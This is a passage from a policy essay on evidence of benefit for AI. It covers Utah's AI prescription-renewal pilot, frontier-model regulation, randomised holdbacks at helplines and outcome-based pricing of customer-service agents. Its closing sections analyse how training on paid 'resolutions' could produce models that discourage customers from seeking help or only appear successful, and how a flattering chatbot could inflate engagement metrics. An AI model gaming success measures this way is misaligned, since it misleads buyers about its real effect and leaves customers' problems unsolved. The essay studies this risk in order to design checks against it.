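Decent evidence supports the fourth. Germany's rules led the makers of every permanently listed health app to submit a randomised trial, while only 6 of the 691 device summaries that Lin and colleagues reviewed described one. The products differ, but the gap is large. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a firm will usually launch a product on weaker evidence than a regulator would accept, so a regulator with a veto makes it test more. Firms that expect to seek approval for later products also have a reason to keep the regulator's trust. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that fines are a weak substitute,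 because large technology companies can budget for them.

Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise. Suppose a tool has a probability p of working, and brings a benefit of B per year if it does and a harm of H per year if it doesn't. Proof takes D years. If the regulator approves the tool immediately and it turns out to be useless, it stays on the market for W years. Requiring proof first is better when

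(1 − p) × H × W > p × B × D.

If a tool has a 70% chance of working, a trial takes a year, and a useless tool does as much harm per year as a good one does good, requiring proof before approval is better only when a useless tool would otherwise stay in use for more than about 2.3 years. The drug Makena stayed in use for 12 years. In Germany, decisions on provisionally approved apps have taken 20 months on average, so approving first would be the better choice there under these assumptions. If a useless tool does only a tenth as much harm as a good one does good, it would have to stay in use for about 23 years to justify waiting for proof.

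The case for requiring proof of benefit before release is strongest for tools that are risky or hard to withdraw. For cheap, low-risk software, a regulator that can reliably withdraw products that fail may do more good by approving early.

#### Delay also costs lives

The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the American market, and that patients lost more from the law than they gained. Other researchers have pointed out that the number was already falling before the law. Still, the harm from delay is easy to overlook, because nobody can identify the patients an unapproved product would have saved.

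The founders of Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, defended their product by writing that "the status quo is the biggest risk", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*. They cited 125,000 American deaths a year among people who don't take their medicine as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, one of the founders, attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. Applied to the deaths, that share would be 37,500 a year, but some of those patients can't afford the medicine or need a new prescription, which the AI can't write. The deaths are evidence that the problem is serious, but not that Doctronic's product reduces it.

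#### General tools, personal choices and small companies

Regulators approve a drug for a specific use, but a chatbot has many uses, so it is hard to decide what its maker should prove. A regulator can avoid part of this difficulty by approving particular uses instead of the underlying model. For example, it could let a company sell a general assistant without a trial, but require one before the company offers the assistant as a treatment for depression.

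This also partly answers the objection that the state shouldn't decide what people value. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing*, by Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, argues against a licensing system for AI. If someone likes talking to a chatbot in the evening, a regulator has no good reason to demand a trial. American law already treats dietary supplements in roughly this way. Companies can sell them without proving that they work, but can't claim that they treat a disease. Because the law leaves the choice to buyers, plenty of useless supplements sell well. The argument for leaving the choice to users is much weaker when a clinic or a benefits office chooses the tool and its decisions affect someone else.

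Requiring proof of benefit also favours large companies. A $2 million trial costs $1 per user for a company with two million users and $100 per user for one with 20,000. Public funding for trials would reduce small companies' disadvantage, as would shared trials in which several of them use one control group.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing a staged form of approval. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules to let a company try out an AI product under supervision. In January 2026 it signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, whose AI refills prescriptions. Federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

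In Utah, a patient can pay $4 to renew a prescription through an AI. The AI confirms the medicine, asks about side effects and allergies, checks for interactions with other drugs and asks whether the treatment still works. It then recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible, for conditions such as diabetes, high blood pressure and depression. The AI can't prescribe controlled substances, start a new medicine or change a treatment.

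The pilot has three phases, which Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes:

1. A physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. The AI issues the renewal, and a clinician reviews it soon afterwards.
3. The AI renews prescriptions largely by itself, and clinicians check a random sample.

According to Healthesystems, the first phase covers 250 patients and the second covers 1,000. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* puts the first threshold at 250 renewals in each drug class, which would mean far more checking.

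#### What the first results measure

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a physician, and the physicians thought 31% of those referrals were too cautious. Of every 100 requests, physicians therefore accepted about 66 renewals at once, wanted more information on 6 or 7, and considered about 9 of the 28 referrals unnecessary.

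A second physician then reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information. At least one of the two was satisfied with 97% of the renewals the AI recommended. This figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second physician did not review the renewals that the first had accepted, and might have objected to some of them. The state has started an independent review.

A small first phase also provides little evidence about rare harm. If 250 patients produce 180 renewals and none of them causes serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 180, or 1.7%. (Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a standard upper limit when no event has occurred.) At 100,000 renewals a year, that rate would mean about 1,700 serious harms. Another 1,000 patients without an incident would lower the limit to about 0.3%. The state also needs to know how often serious harm occurs when physicians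 renew prescriptions, so that it can compare the two rates.

After the first three months, there was almost no evidence of benefit to report. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledges that robust evidence is lacking because most outcome measures are planned for later phases, after safety is established. Patients had mentioned round-the-clock availability and help in several languages. Pavelle says that repeat use is "off the charts", but people may come back because the service is convenient, whether or not they take their medicine more regularly.

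Checking safety first is sensible, as drug companies do. But their later phases normally include a control group, and nothing published about Utah's phases describes one. The state could add one cheaply in the second phase by randomly offering some patients the AI at once and others after six months. The outcome could be a gap of a week or more without medicine, which can be measured from pharmacy records. If 20% of patients have such a gap without the AI and 15% have one with it, the standard formula gives a sample size of about 900 patients per group. The 1,000 patients planned for the second phase would therefore be enough if the state added a similar number of controls. The third phase could then begin only if gaps were rarer with the AI and it had stayed within the safety limit.

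#### Who decides whether to continue

The state set out to judge safety rather than benefit. The department told the medical board that its task is to decide whether a company uses AI "safely enough to merit temporary regulatory relief." It also emphasises that an agreement is not an endorsement, but patients who see that the state has allowed the service may not realise this.

In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and pointed out that it receives monthly reports and can cancel the pilot. The two sides have since formed a working group. They would have had less to argue about if the state had published the conditions for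 moving between phases and consulted the board on them beforehand.

In October Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually give patients care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The programme now extends to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. The state also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*), which is an improvement on relying on a company's own physicians.

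### How well the drug model fits frontier AI

Utah approved one service for one task, but some proposals would apply drug-style approval to frontier models themselves. Carpenter and Ezell give the most careful analysis of whether that could work. They define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. They identify the conditions that make this possible for drugs and ask whether frontier AI meets them. The last column of the table applies the same conditions to Utah's pilot.

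| What the regulator needs | New drug | Frontier model | Doctronic in Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product with clear boundaries | One molecule | Developers and users can modify it | One service, though updates change it |
| Firms it can identify | The company that applies | A few large developers, but many firms that adapt their models | The company that signed the agreement |
| Harms it can define and count | Liver damage, deaths | Some dangers have never occurred | Harmful renewals |
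| Sight of the testing | Companies register trials | Developers hold most of the information | Monthly reports |
| A way to stop unapproved use | Insurers and pharmacies help | Work can move abroad or stay hidden | Pharmacists can refer renewals to a physician |

Carpenter and Ezell think the biggest obstacles for frontier models are enforcement and the lack of good ways to measure catastrophic risk. Researchers can count liver injuries among thousands of patients in a drug trial, but nobody has a sample of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a probability. Testers can look for dangerous behaviour, but mostly in scenarios they have already imagined, much as banks' stress tests before 2008 did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model can also do damage before release if someone steals it or if it misbehaves inside the company, so an approval decision at launch may come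 too late.

Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible for AI. The FDA had no veto over most drugs in 1906 and acquired its powers gradually, as statistics and clinical trials improved. Regulators may be able to detect large training runs because they need so much computing power. European drug regulators were once more lenient than the FDA and later moved towards its standards, so competition between countries doesn't always weaken the rules. But they concede that learning by experience is a poor plan if the first serious mistake is irreversible.

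Their doubts are mainly about measuring danger, and they apply less to requiring proof of benefit for a particular use. A regulator can count missed doses or delayed diagnoses in ordinary samples, and the company has a strong incentive to report good results. Defining the product remains a problem, because an update can change a service's effect on patients overnight.

Libertarian critics object to any approval system. The Cato Institute warned in July 2026 that officials would favour well-connected companies and punish others for political reasons. Yet it found the informal American system worse in some ways. A White House order had set up voluntary testing of frontier models, but when Anthropic widened access to two of its models, the government imposed export controls and the company had to shut both models down for weeks. Nobody had published a standard for the models to meet. A formal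 process would at least require the government to give reasons and allow companies to appeal.

### What frontier developers have to show

Current rules and proposals for frontier models deal almost only with danger. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that the accompanying code of practice calls for independent outside evaluators, and that an Illinois law requires a yearly audit of large developers' compliance with its safety rules. The AI Act also sets requirements, including accuracy and human oversight, for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but employers won't have to show that an AI system chooses better staff than their managers did.

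Companies' own rules also focus on safety. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its next stage of use. The company reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. It has no equivalent process for showing that a model is beneficial.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed some of the most detailed legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) bases it on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

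In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model only because of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that makes these worse. A safe but useless model would pass. He also asks drug regulators to move faster and accept more surrogate outcomes, because he expects AI to produce better drugs. Larger effects would allow smaller trials, but the record of accelerated approval is a reason to start confirmatory trials before granting approval.

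Two proposals for checking frontier models before release would test only their safety, not their benefit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses an American proposal that would require a government centre to evaluate each frontier model before release. The centre could not block the model, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a stronger check, in which regulators could demand more tests or safeguards before authorising a release.

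There are good reasons for this focus. Paying customers can often judge a general assistant for themselves, but people who never use it can't protect themselves from a cyberattack that it makes easier. The available evidence also differs from that in medicine. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that the science of evaluating AI is too immature to rely on randomised trials as medicine does, so policymakers should also use simulations, adversarial tests and historical cases.

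### Benefit to users and harm to others

A drug regulator can weigh benefit against harm because the same patient usually experiences both. Someone with cancer may accept severe side effects for a good chance of living longer. With a frontier model, the user may benefit while other people bear the risk, so evidence that users benefit isn't enough to show that the model is safe to release.

A trial of benefit would probably miss such harm. Suppose 10,000 people each save an hour a week by using a new model for six months, and none uses it to attack anyone. By the rule used for Utah's renewals, the true rate of attackers could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would be 30,000 people among 100 million users. The trial's volunteers also know that researchers are watching them, and somebody planning a cyberattack is unlikely to sign up. A longer trial would improve the estimate of time saved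 but do little about either problem.

A large total benefit does not make up for harm to outsiders. If a model saves its users a billion hours and helps one of them release a pathogen, the people who fall ill have not agreed to the exchange and may have gained nothing from it. Regulators in other industries set a separate limit on harm to outsiders. For example, an airline can't fly an unsafe plane over a city, however much its passengers value the trip.

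For a frontier model, a regulator should apply the safety limit first, using tests for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Evidence of benefit can then affect the price, the claims a company may make and the uses a regulator permits, but it should not loosen the safety limit.

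## Applying the approach to frontier models

A frontier model that stays within its safety limit may still do little good in a particular job. Finding out whether it helps is harder than for a chest X-ray tool, because the model has thousands of uses, its developer may replace it within weeks, and many users pay nothing. Most of these problems have workable solutions, though some require many cases.

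### Test the claim about a use

No trial could cover everything people do with a general model. Payers and buyers, like regulators, can instead ask for evidence about a particular use. For example, they might test whether callers to a particular helpline are more likely to get their problem solved if staff can use the model.

Evidence from one use is of little help in judging another. A school that wants a maths tutor, for example, learns almost nothing from the Penda trials. Public bodies should therefore start with uses in which a mistake would do serious harm and the person affected didn't choose the tool.

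### A helpline that keeps some callers without the model

Suppose a government helpline takes 2 million calls a year, and its staff use a frontier model that looks up the rules and suggests answers. A computer randomly assigns 10% of callers to staff who work without the model, and this randomised holdback continues for as long as the helpline uses the model. A call counts as resolved if the caller doesn't contact the service again about the same problem within seven days.

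| | With the model | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in a year | 1,800,000 | 200,000 |
| Resolved calls | 1,152,000 | 120,000 |
| Share resolved | 64% | 60% |

Staff would have resolved 60% of the 1.8 million calls anyway, which is 1,080,000. The model is therefore responsible for 72,000 of the 1,152,000 resolved calls, and a buyer paying per resolved call would pay for 16 times the model's true effect.

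At $0.99 per resolved call, the bill comes to $1.14 million, or about $16 for each additional call resolved. That could still be good value. If the model also saves a minute of staff time per call, at $30 an hour, the helpline saves $900,000, which it can measure with the same holdback. The main problem is that the bill hardly changes with the model's effect. It would be 94% as large if the model made no difference, and only 3% larger if the model raised resolution to 66%, a 50% larger effect.

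The helpline could instead pay a modest fixed fee plus, say, $10 for each additional resolved call. The second part would be worth $720,000 a year, and a useless model would earn nothing from it on average. The 95% margin of error on the yearly effect is

1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 1,800,000 + 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 200,000) = 0.0023

or about 0.2 percentage points. The number of additional resolved calls is therefore between about 68,000 and 76,000, which is accurate enough for an invoice. A single month's estimate has a margin of about 0.8 points, so the helpline could pay provisionally each month and settle the account once a year.

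#### Comparing one version with the next

The holdback can also be used to evaluate updates to the model. Suppose the share of calls resolved with the model rises from 64% in March to 66% in April, just after the developer releases an update. If the share resolved without the model rose from 60% to 64% in the same period, perhaps because a wave of complicated claims had ended, the model's effect fell from 4 points to 2, though the developer will probably credit the update for the higher resolution rate. Each monthly effect has a margin of error of 0.8 points, so the difference between two of them has a margin of about 1.1 points, and the 2-point fall is probably real.

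The helpline can compare the old and new versions more precisely by splitting the other 90% of callers evenly between them for a month. That would measure the difference to within about half a point. The helpline could compare two developers' models in the same way.

#### Keeping the comparison honest

The computer should assign callers, identified by phone number or account, rather than individual calls. Otherwise someone whose first call failed with the model might ring back and reach staff without it, and each group would end up dealing with the other's failures. Repeat contact can be very common. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, a study of customer service on Taobao, the Chinese company Alibaba's main shopping site, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days.

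Companies already randomise customers this way. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes an online retailer that randomly gave some of 44,614 shoppers an AI agent to answer questions before they bought. The others got an automatic notice that no one was available. That was the retailer's existing practice, but it is a very weak stand-in for a staffed helpline.

Few companies keep the comparison going. Alibaba's trial of its AI agent lasted 17 days, and the company gave the agent to all of its workers the next day. *SQR* (2018), a paper on how to run online experiments, warns that most long-term holdouts end without anyone learning anything, and advises starting one only with a clear objective. Tying the yearly payment to the holdback would provide that objective.

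American energy companies provide a precedent for this. Many of them send customers home energy reports, which compare a household's energy use with its neighbours'. ACEEE's *Home Energy Reports Deliver Real Savings* (2026), published by a non-profit that promotes energy efficiency, reports that customers randomly chosen to get the reports still save more energy than the others after many years. The companies have a good reason to leave some customers out, because ACEEE says a company that sends the reports to everyone has no control group and can no longer claim the savings.

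Holding back 10% of callers from the model means about 8,000 fewer people a year have their problem solved. The held-back callers still get the ordinary service, and the helpline can shrink the group once it trusts the result. A 2% holdback would reduce the number to 1,600 but widen the yearly margin of error to about half a percentage point.

#### Why a small service can't do this

The margin of error depends mostly on how many people are in the holdback, so the method fails for small services.

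| Calls a year | Margin on the yearly effect | Margin on a monthly effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| 200,000 | 0.7 points | 2.5 points |
| 20,000 | 2.3 points | 7.8 points |

With 20,000 calls a year, a true effect of 4 points could easily appear as 2 or 6, and a monthly figure would be useless. Withholding the tool from half of the callers would cut the yearly margin of error to 1.3 points, but those callers would go without something that might help them. ACEEE reports the same difficulty among small energy companies, which often have too few customers to detect the small savings from the reports. A small service would do better to share a trial with others.

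### When the benefit depends on the organisation

Two helplines could buy the same model and get opposite results, depending on how skilled their workers are. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week trial in which Alibaba randomly gave some of its 5,940 customer service workers an AI assistant that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions. On average, chats got shorter and customers' ratings rose, but customers were as likely as before to return with the same problem within three days. Workers with the lowest past ratings improved most, while the top fifth got worse ratings and more repeat contacts. These top workers also spent more time away from each chat, which suggests that the assistant interrupted their routine.

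Such an assistant might therefore benefit a helpline with mostly new staff but harm one with experienced staff. The developer controls neither the staff nor their training, so it can reasonably resist a contract that makes it liable for both.

The later Alibaba trial shows how much the surrounding process can matter. An AI agent handled simple chats while a worker supervised. When software called the worker in because the customer had become frustrated, the chat took 41% longer than a similar chat handled by a person throughout, and the chance of a repeat contact was 6 percentage points higher. When the worker stepped in earlier on their own judgement, repeat contacts were about 3 percentage points lower, though that result is statistically weak. Wang and colleagues matched these chats with similar ones instead of randomising them, so the frustrated customers may have had harder problems.

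The best approach is to contract with whoever controls the whole service. That might be a software company that buys the model from a laboratory and supplies it along with the instructions and training. The company can decide how much risk to accept for each client. The client should commit to doing its part, as American school districts do when they guarantee that pupils will attend tutoring sessions. A laboratory that wants to make a general claim could publish results from many sites, including the worst ones, so that buyers can look for a site like their own.

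### Free use, with nobody to withhold payment

When people use a chatbot for free, there is no payer to withhold a fee. An outside body can't run a holdback either, because someone who can't open one free chatbot will open another. But the developer can randomise which features or versions its users get, as large online companies routinely do. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year.

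These experiments usually measure what matters to the company, such as how many people return each day, and this can be misleading about benefit. When Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse, people reworded their searches more to finish the same task, and only gradually came back less often. Facebook removed some of its quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. The group was more active on most measures after a month, but less active after two years. A chatbot that flatters people or makes them ask three questions instead of one could look successful on these measures for months.

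Independent researchers can get better evidence by paying people to stop using a chatbot. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Those users reported slightly higher wellbeing but knew less about the news. Paying 1,500 chatbot users $100 each for a similar study would cost $150,000, which a research funder could afford. Such a study would attract people who don't mind giving up their chatbot, so it would probably understate the benefit to those who rely on it most.

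Trial results couldn't change the price of a free chatbot, but they could support an advertising rule like the one for dietary supplements. A developer would need a trial before claiming that its chatbot improves exam results.

### People who never use the model

A model can affect people who never use it. In the second Alibaba trial, the AI agent handled only simple chats, about 6% of the total. Those chats became 16.8% shorter. The other 94%, which people handled entirely, became 1.8% shorter and got slightly better ratings, because workers had more attention to give them. If the two types of chat are about equally long, well over half of the time saved came from chats without AI involvement.

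If the model frees staff time at the helpline, the queue gets shorter for everyone, including the callers in the holdback. Comparing the two groups would therefore understate the benefit, and a developer could fairly complain. The helpline could check for this by occasionally randomising whole call centres instead of callers, but a precise estimate would require many centres, or many weeks of switching the model on and off.

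A trial can also overstate an AI's benefit. An AI that writes better job applications helps the person who uses it, but the interview they win may come at another applicant's expense. A trial that randomised individuals would show a benefit even if the total number of people hired never changed. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues measured this effect for another kind of help in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013). They randomised how many young jobseekers in each of 235 French areas were offered intensive help finding work. Those offered it found work sooner, partly at the expense of jobseekers who weren't.

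Before the study begins, a buyer should decide whose outcomes count. Severe harm to outsiders, such as a cyberattack, still comes under the separate safety limit.

### What the trials cost and who could share them

Randomising callers costs almost nothing once the software exists. The main expenses are hiring an independent evaluator and collecting outcomes that the software doesn't record. Suppose the large helpline pays an evaluator $100,000 a year, plus $10 each for follow-up interviews with 400 callers a month from each group, to check whether calls recorded as resolved solved the problem. The total is $196,000 a year, or about 10 cents per call. The same evaluation would cost a service with 20,000 calls a year almost $10 per call.

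Short studies can reduce the cost if early results predict later ones. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of cases. That is encouraging, but the analysis compared a business measure with itself at a later date, so it doesn't show that a two-week measure predicts whether people are better off. The workshop's experts still saw no substitute for well-run long experiments, both for finding good early measures and for checking them. Few companies run enough of these experiments, which is a reason to share the work.

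One proposal for shared testing is the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), which has its base at Virginia State University. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe how it is meant to work:

1. Sponsoring organisations help to design realistic tasks for their sector. A transport company might want to know which steps in routing freight can run without a dispatcher.
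2. Large panels of remote participants do the tasks with commercial AI systems, and record where they corrected, ignored or gave up on them.
3. Scripted chatbot sessions run through the same tasks, to show how the system performs without real users.
4. People and a language model classify both sets of records under the same headings.
5. A "metrics hub" regularly publishes the results, such as how much AI output people have to redo.

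This should detect the kind of failure seen in the Oxford trial, where good models didn't help their users. It would also spare each organisation the cost of building its own tests, and the results wouldn't depend on vendors' reporting.

FRAME would measure performance in use more than downstream benefit. Participants work on stand-in tasks, partly to protect them from harm, so the tests can't directly measure benefits such as faster freight delivery. FRAME compares people using the AI with the AI alone, but a buyer also needs to know how people do without it. FRAME could add a randomly assigned group that works without AI fairly cheaply, since it will already have the panels and the scoring. Dependence on sponsors is another weakness if they can choose tasks that suit them, so FRAME should publish the tasks and the planned analysis before each test.

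A body like FRAME could also organise trials in real services. A hundred helplines with 20,000 calls each would together match the large helpline's 2 million calls, and could measure the average effect almost as precisely. The average wouldn't show whether any particular helpline gained, but it would be much better evidence than any of them could produce alone.

### What vendors already charge for

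Software companies have already begun to charge by result. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which 23% of companies that build AI products used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier. Outcome-based pricing has gone furthest in customer service because finished conversations are easy to count.

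Intercom, Salesforce and Zendesk, which all sell customer service software, publish what they count as a resolution.

| Product | What counts as a paid resolution | Price | If the customer leaves in silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom's Fin | The customer asks for no more help after Fin's last answer | $0.99 | Intercom charges |
| Salesforce's Help Agent | At least two turns of messages, no negative final feedback, and no transfer to a person unless the final feedback is positive | $2 | Salesforce charges after two hours |
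| Zendesk's AI agents | No follow-up for 72 hours, and a language model judges that the customer got what they needed | About $1.20 to $1.50 | Zendesk charges only if the language model approves |

Sher confirms in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that Intercom can charge even when Fin hasn't helped the customer. If a customer is frustrated with Fin's answer and leaves, Intercom charges unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation, but not if they phone instead, because that starts a new contact. It also charges for some transfers to staff, if the client has set up the procedure that way.

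In its launch announcement, Salesforce promised no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". Martin, in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, asked a Salesforce product executive about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor. The executive replied that the company has "no visibility" into why people leave. So under its rules, Salesforce charges $2 for anyone who exchanges enough messages and leaves without complaining.

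Zendesk's definition, in force since May 2026, is the best of the three. It gives customers 72 hours to come back, and a conversation that fails a language model's check doesn't use up any of the client's paid allowance. But the model reads only the text of the conversation. If an agent writes that a refund is on its way but it never goes through, the text still looks like a success.

It is unclear how often a customer's silence hides an unresolved problem. Fin's own guide, *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, acknowledges that counting conversations that end without a transfer can't separate satisfied customers from those who gave up. In the forum discussion *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (evidueMaker, 2026), one Fin client with about 2,000 conversations a month said that audits typically found only a handful of false resolutions, which it mostly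 blamed on customers not following Fin's directions. That is reassuring, but it is one company's informal check. The 43% repeat rate at Alibaba, where people handled most of the chats, suggests that other services could find many more false resolutions. Another participant in the discussion explained how to check, by matching Fin's list of resolved customers with email and phone records from the next 72 hours and the next seven days.

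#### OpenAI and payment on success

On 30 August 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that OpenAI had begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer support conversation. OpenAI had not announced the option. According to TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*, the prices and terms are unknown, so outsiders can't tell who decides whether a task succeeded. The change is still notable because OpenAI has mostly sold its models by the token, and under this option it bears the cost of failed attempts.

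Other vendors are trying to tie prices more closely to clients' financial results. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* reports that Salesforce negotiates some contracts based on how much its AI increases a client's revenue or cuts its costs. 董's *Salesforce为例，AI改变软件“定价模式”* reports that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, would like to charge $2 because the AI earned the client $20 or $40. The same article describes an offer from Cognition, which makes a coding assistant, of up to $10 million in credits if its engineering work is worth less than the client paid. These results are better targets than finished conversations, but using them makes it more important to know what would have happened without the AI. The payments company Stripe has warned that higher sales could come from a marketing campaign or the season, and that clients may argue about the cause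 unless the contract settles it.

None of the three published definitions of a resolution includes a comparison group, so clients pay for completed tasks. The prices can still be reasonable. If a conversation with a person costs the client $5 and Fin truly resolves it for $0.99, the client gains about $4. The client's customers may gain less. In the Alibaba trial, chats that the AI agent finished alone were 65% shorter than similar chats with a person, and customers were no more likely to come back, but they rated the service 0.86 points lower on a five-point scale. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* lists a "saved cancellation" among the results the company charges for. This benefits the company selling the subscription, but quite possibly harms the person who wanted to cancel it.

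### How much revenue each reward can reach

PitchBook estimates that businesses supply about 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Contracts that pay for benefit suit only businesses that handle many similar cases and can count the results, and nobody publishes the share of revenue that comes from them. If it were a fifth of business revenue, such contracts could cover up to 16% of Anthropic's total revenue. If half of each fee depended on results, up to 8% of total revenue would be at risk.

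Many of these businesses may not want such contracts. TNW cites a Futurum Group survey in which 43% of buyers preferred to pay by usage and 27% by outcome. Health insurers can insist on evidence but don't spend enough to matter much to an AI lab. German insurers' spending on prescribed apps over more than five years equals about 3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

Public procurement is small too. Even at ChatGPT's old price, OpenAI's US government users would bring in only about $200 million a year, and the actual deals have cost agencies far less. Public buyers would mainly contribute evidence, because private buyers could learn what works from staged tenders with a right to publish.

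| Decision | What it could do for frontier models | Revenue it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Tie fees to the difference from a holdback in large services | Perhaps 16% of a business-focused developer's revenue, if the guess above is right |
| Procurement | Compare models in public services and publish the results | Probably under 1% directly |
| Approval | Require evidence before a developer sells or advertises the model for a high-stakes use | Only the revenue from those uses, but all of it |

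Approval would cover little of the revenue from general assistants, and rules on frontier releases deal with danger rather than benefit. All three decisions leave out most consumer subscriptions and free use, so they would affect developers that rely on consumers much less than those that rely on businesses.

### Would laboratories build different systems?

Payment by result gives a vendor a strong reason to make its system reliable. If each attempt costs the vendor c and succeeds with probability p, each success costs it c ÷ p on average. Suppose an attempt costs $0.60 and the vendor charges $0.99 per success. At a 50% success rate, each success costs $1.20 and the vendor loses money. It breaks even at about 61%, and at 75% it makes a profit because each success costs only $0.80. Rike and Buchanan report that Intercom charged $0.99 per resolution when it expected each one to cost $1.21,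 and that Fin later became profitable.

Under token pricing, a laboratory earns money from failed attempts as well as successful ones, but Intercom loses money on each failure. As long as companies like Intercom buy models by the token, a laboratory faces financial pressure to avoid failures only when those companies switch to a more reliable model. If OpenAI's reported terms spread, laboratories would face that pressure directly.

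They might then spend more on work that adds little to a benchmark score. The Alibaba results suggest that an AI agent should notice early when a customer is becoming frustrated or a problem is beyond it, and call in a person. A model that handed chats over sooner could resolve fewer by itself but solve more customers' problems.

The paid measure could equally reward leaving problems unsolved. Suppose that out of 100 conversations, Fin solves 50 problems, 10 customers give up in silence, and 40 ask for a person. Intercom charges for 60. It would earn $4.95 more if Fin solved five more problems, or if five of the customers who now ask for a person gave up instead. The second change may be easier to bring about, and the client would see a higher resolution rate in either case.

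This risk is greater with AI than in an ordinary contract. Developers use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards whatever earns a reward in training. If the reward is a resolved conversation, trial and error over millions of conversations could produce answers that make people less likely to ask for help, without anyone at the company intending it. Zendesk's check by a language model would reduce this risk, but a developer that trained its model to pass a similar check might get conversations that only look successful. As in the multitask argument, even an accurate measure of resolution can lead a developer to neglect whatever the contract doesn't pay for.

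The randomised holdback removes some of the reward for gaming. If customers give up and phone a day later, the helpline counts those calls as unresolved, and the difference between the two groups shrinks. But a caller who gives up altogether makes no further contact, just like one whose problem was solved. The buyer needs to interview a random sample from both groups and keep the answers from the developer, which could otherwise train on them. It should also pay for the difference between groups that the interviews confirm. This is a single average, which gives a developer far less to train on than a verdict on every conversation.

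A laboratory with 8% of its revenue at risk would probably still build its models mainly for capability, and greater capability often helps users. The larger effect may come from customers' choices. If the helpline found that a cheaper model with lower benchmark scores resolved one percentage point more of its calls, it could move its whole account to that model the next month. Laboratories would notice if many large services did that and published the results. If those services instead compared the resolution rates that vendors report, laboratories would have more reason to raise the reported rate than to solve callers' problems.
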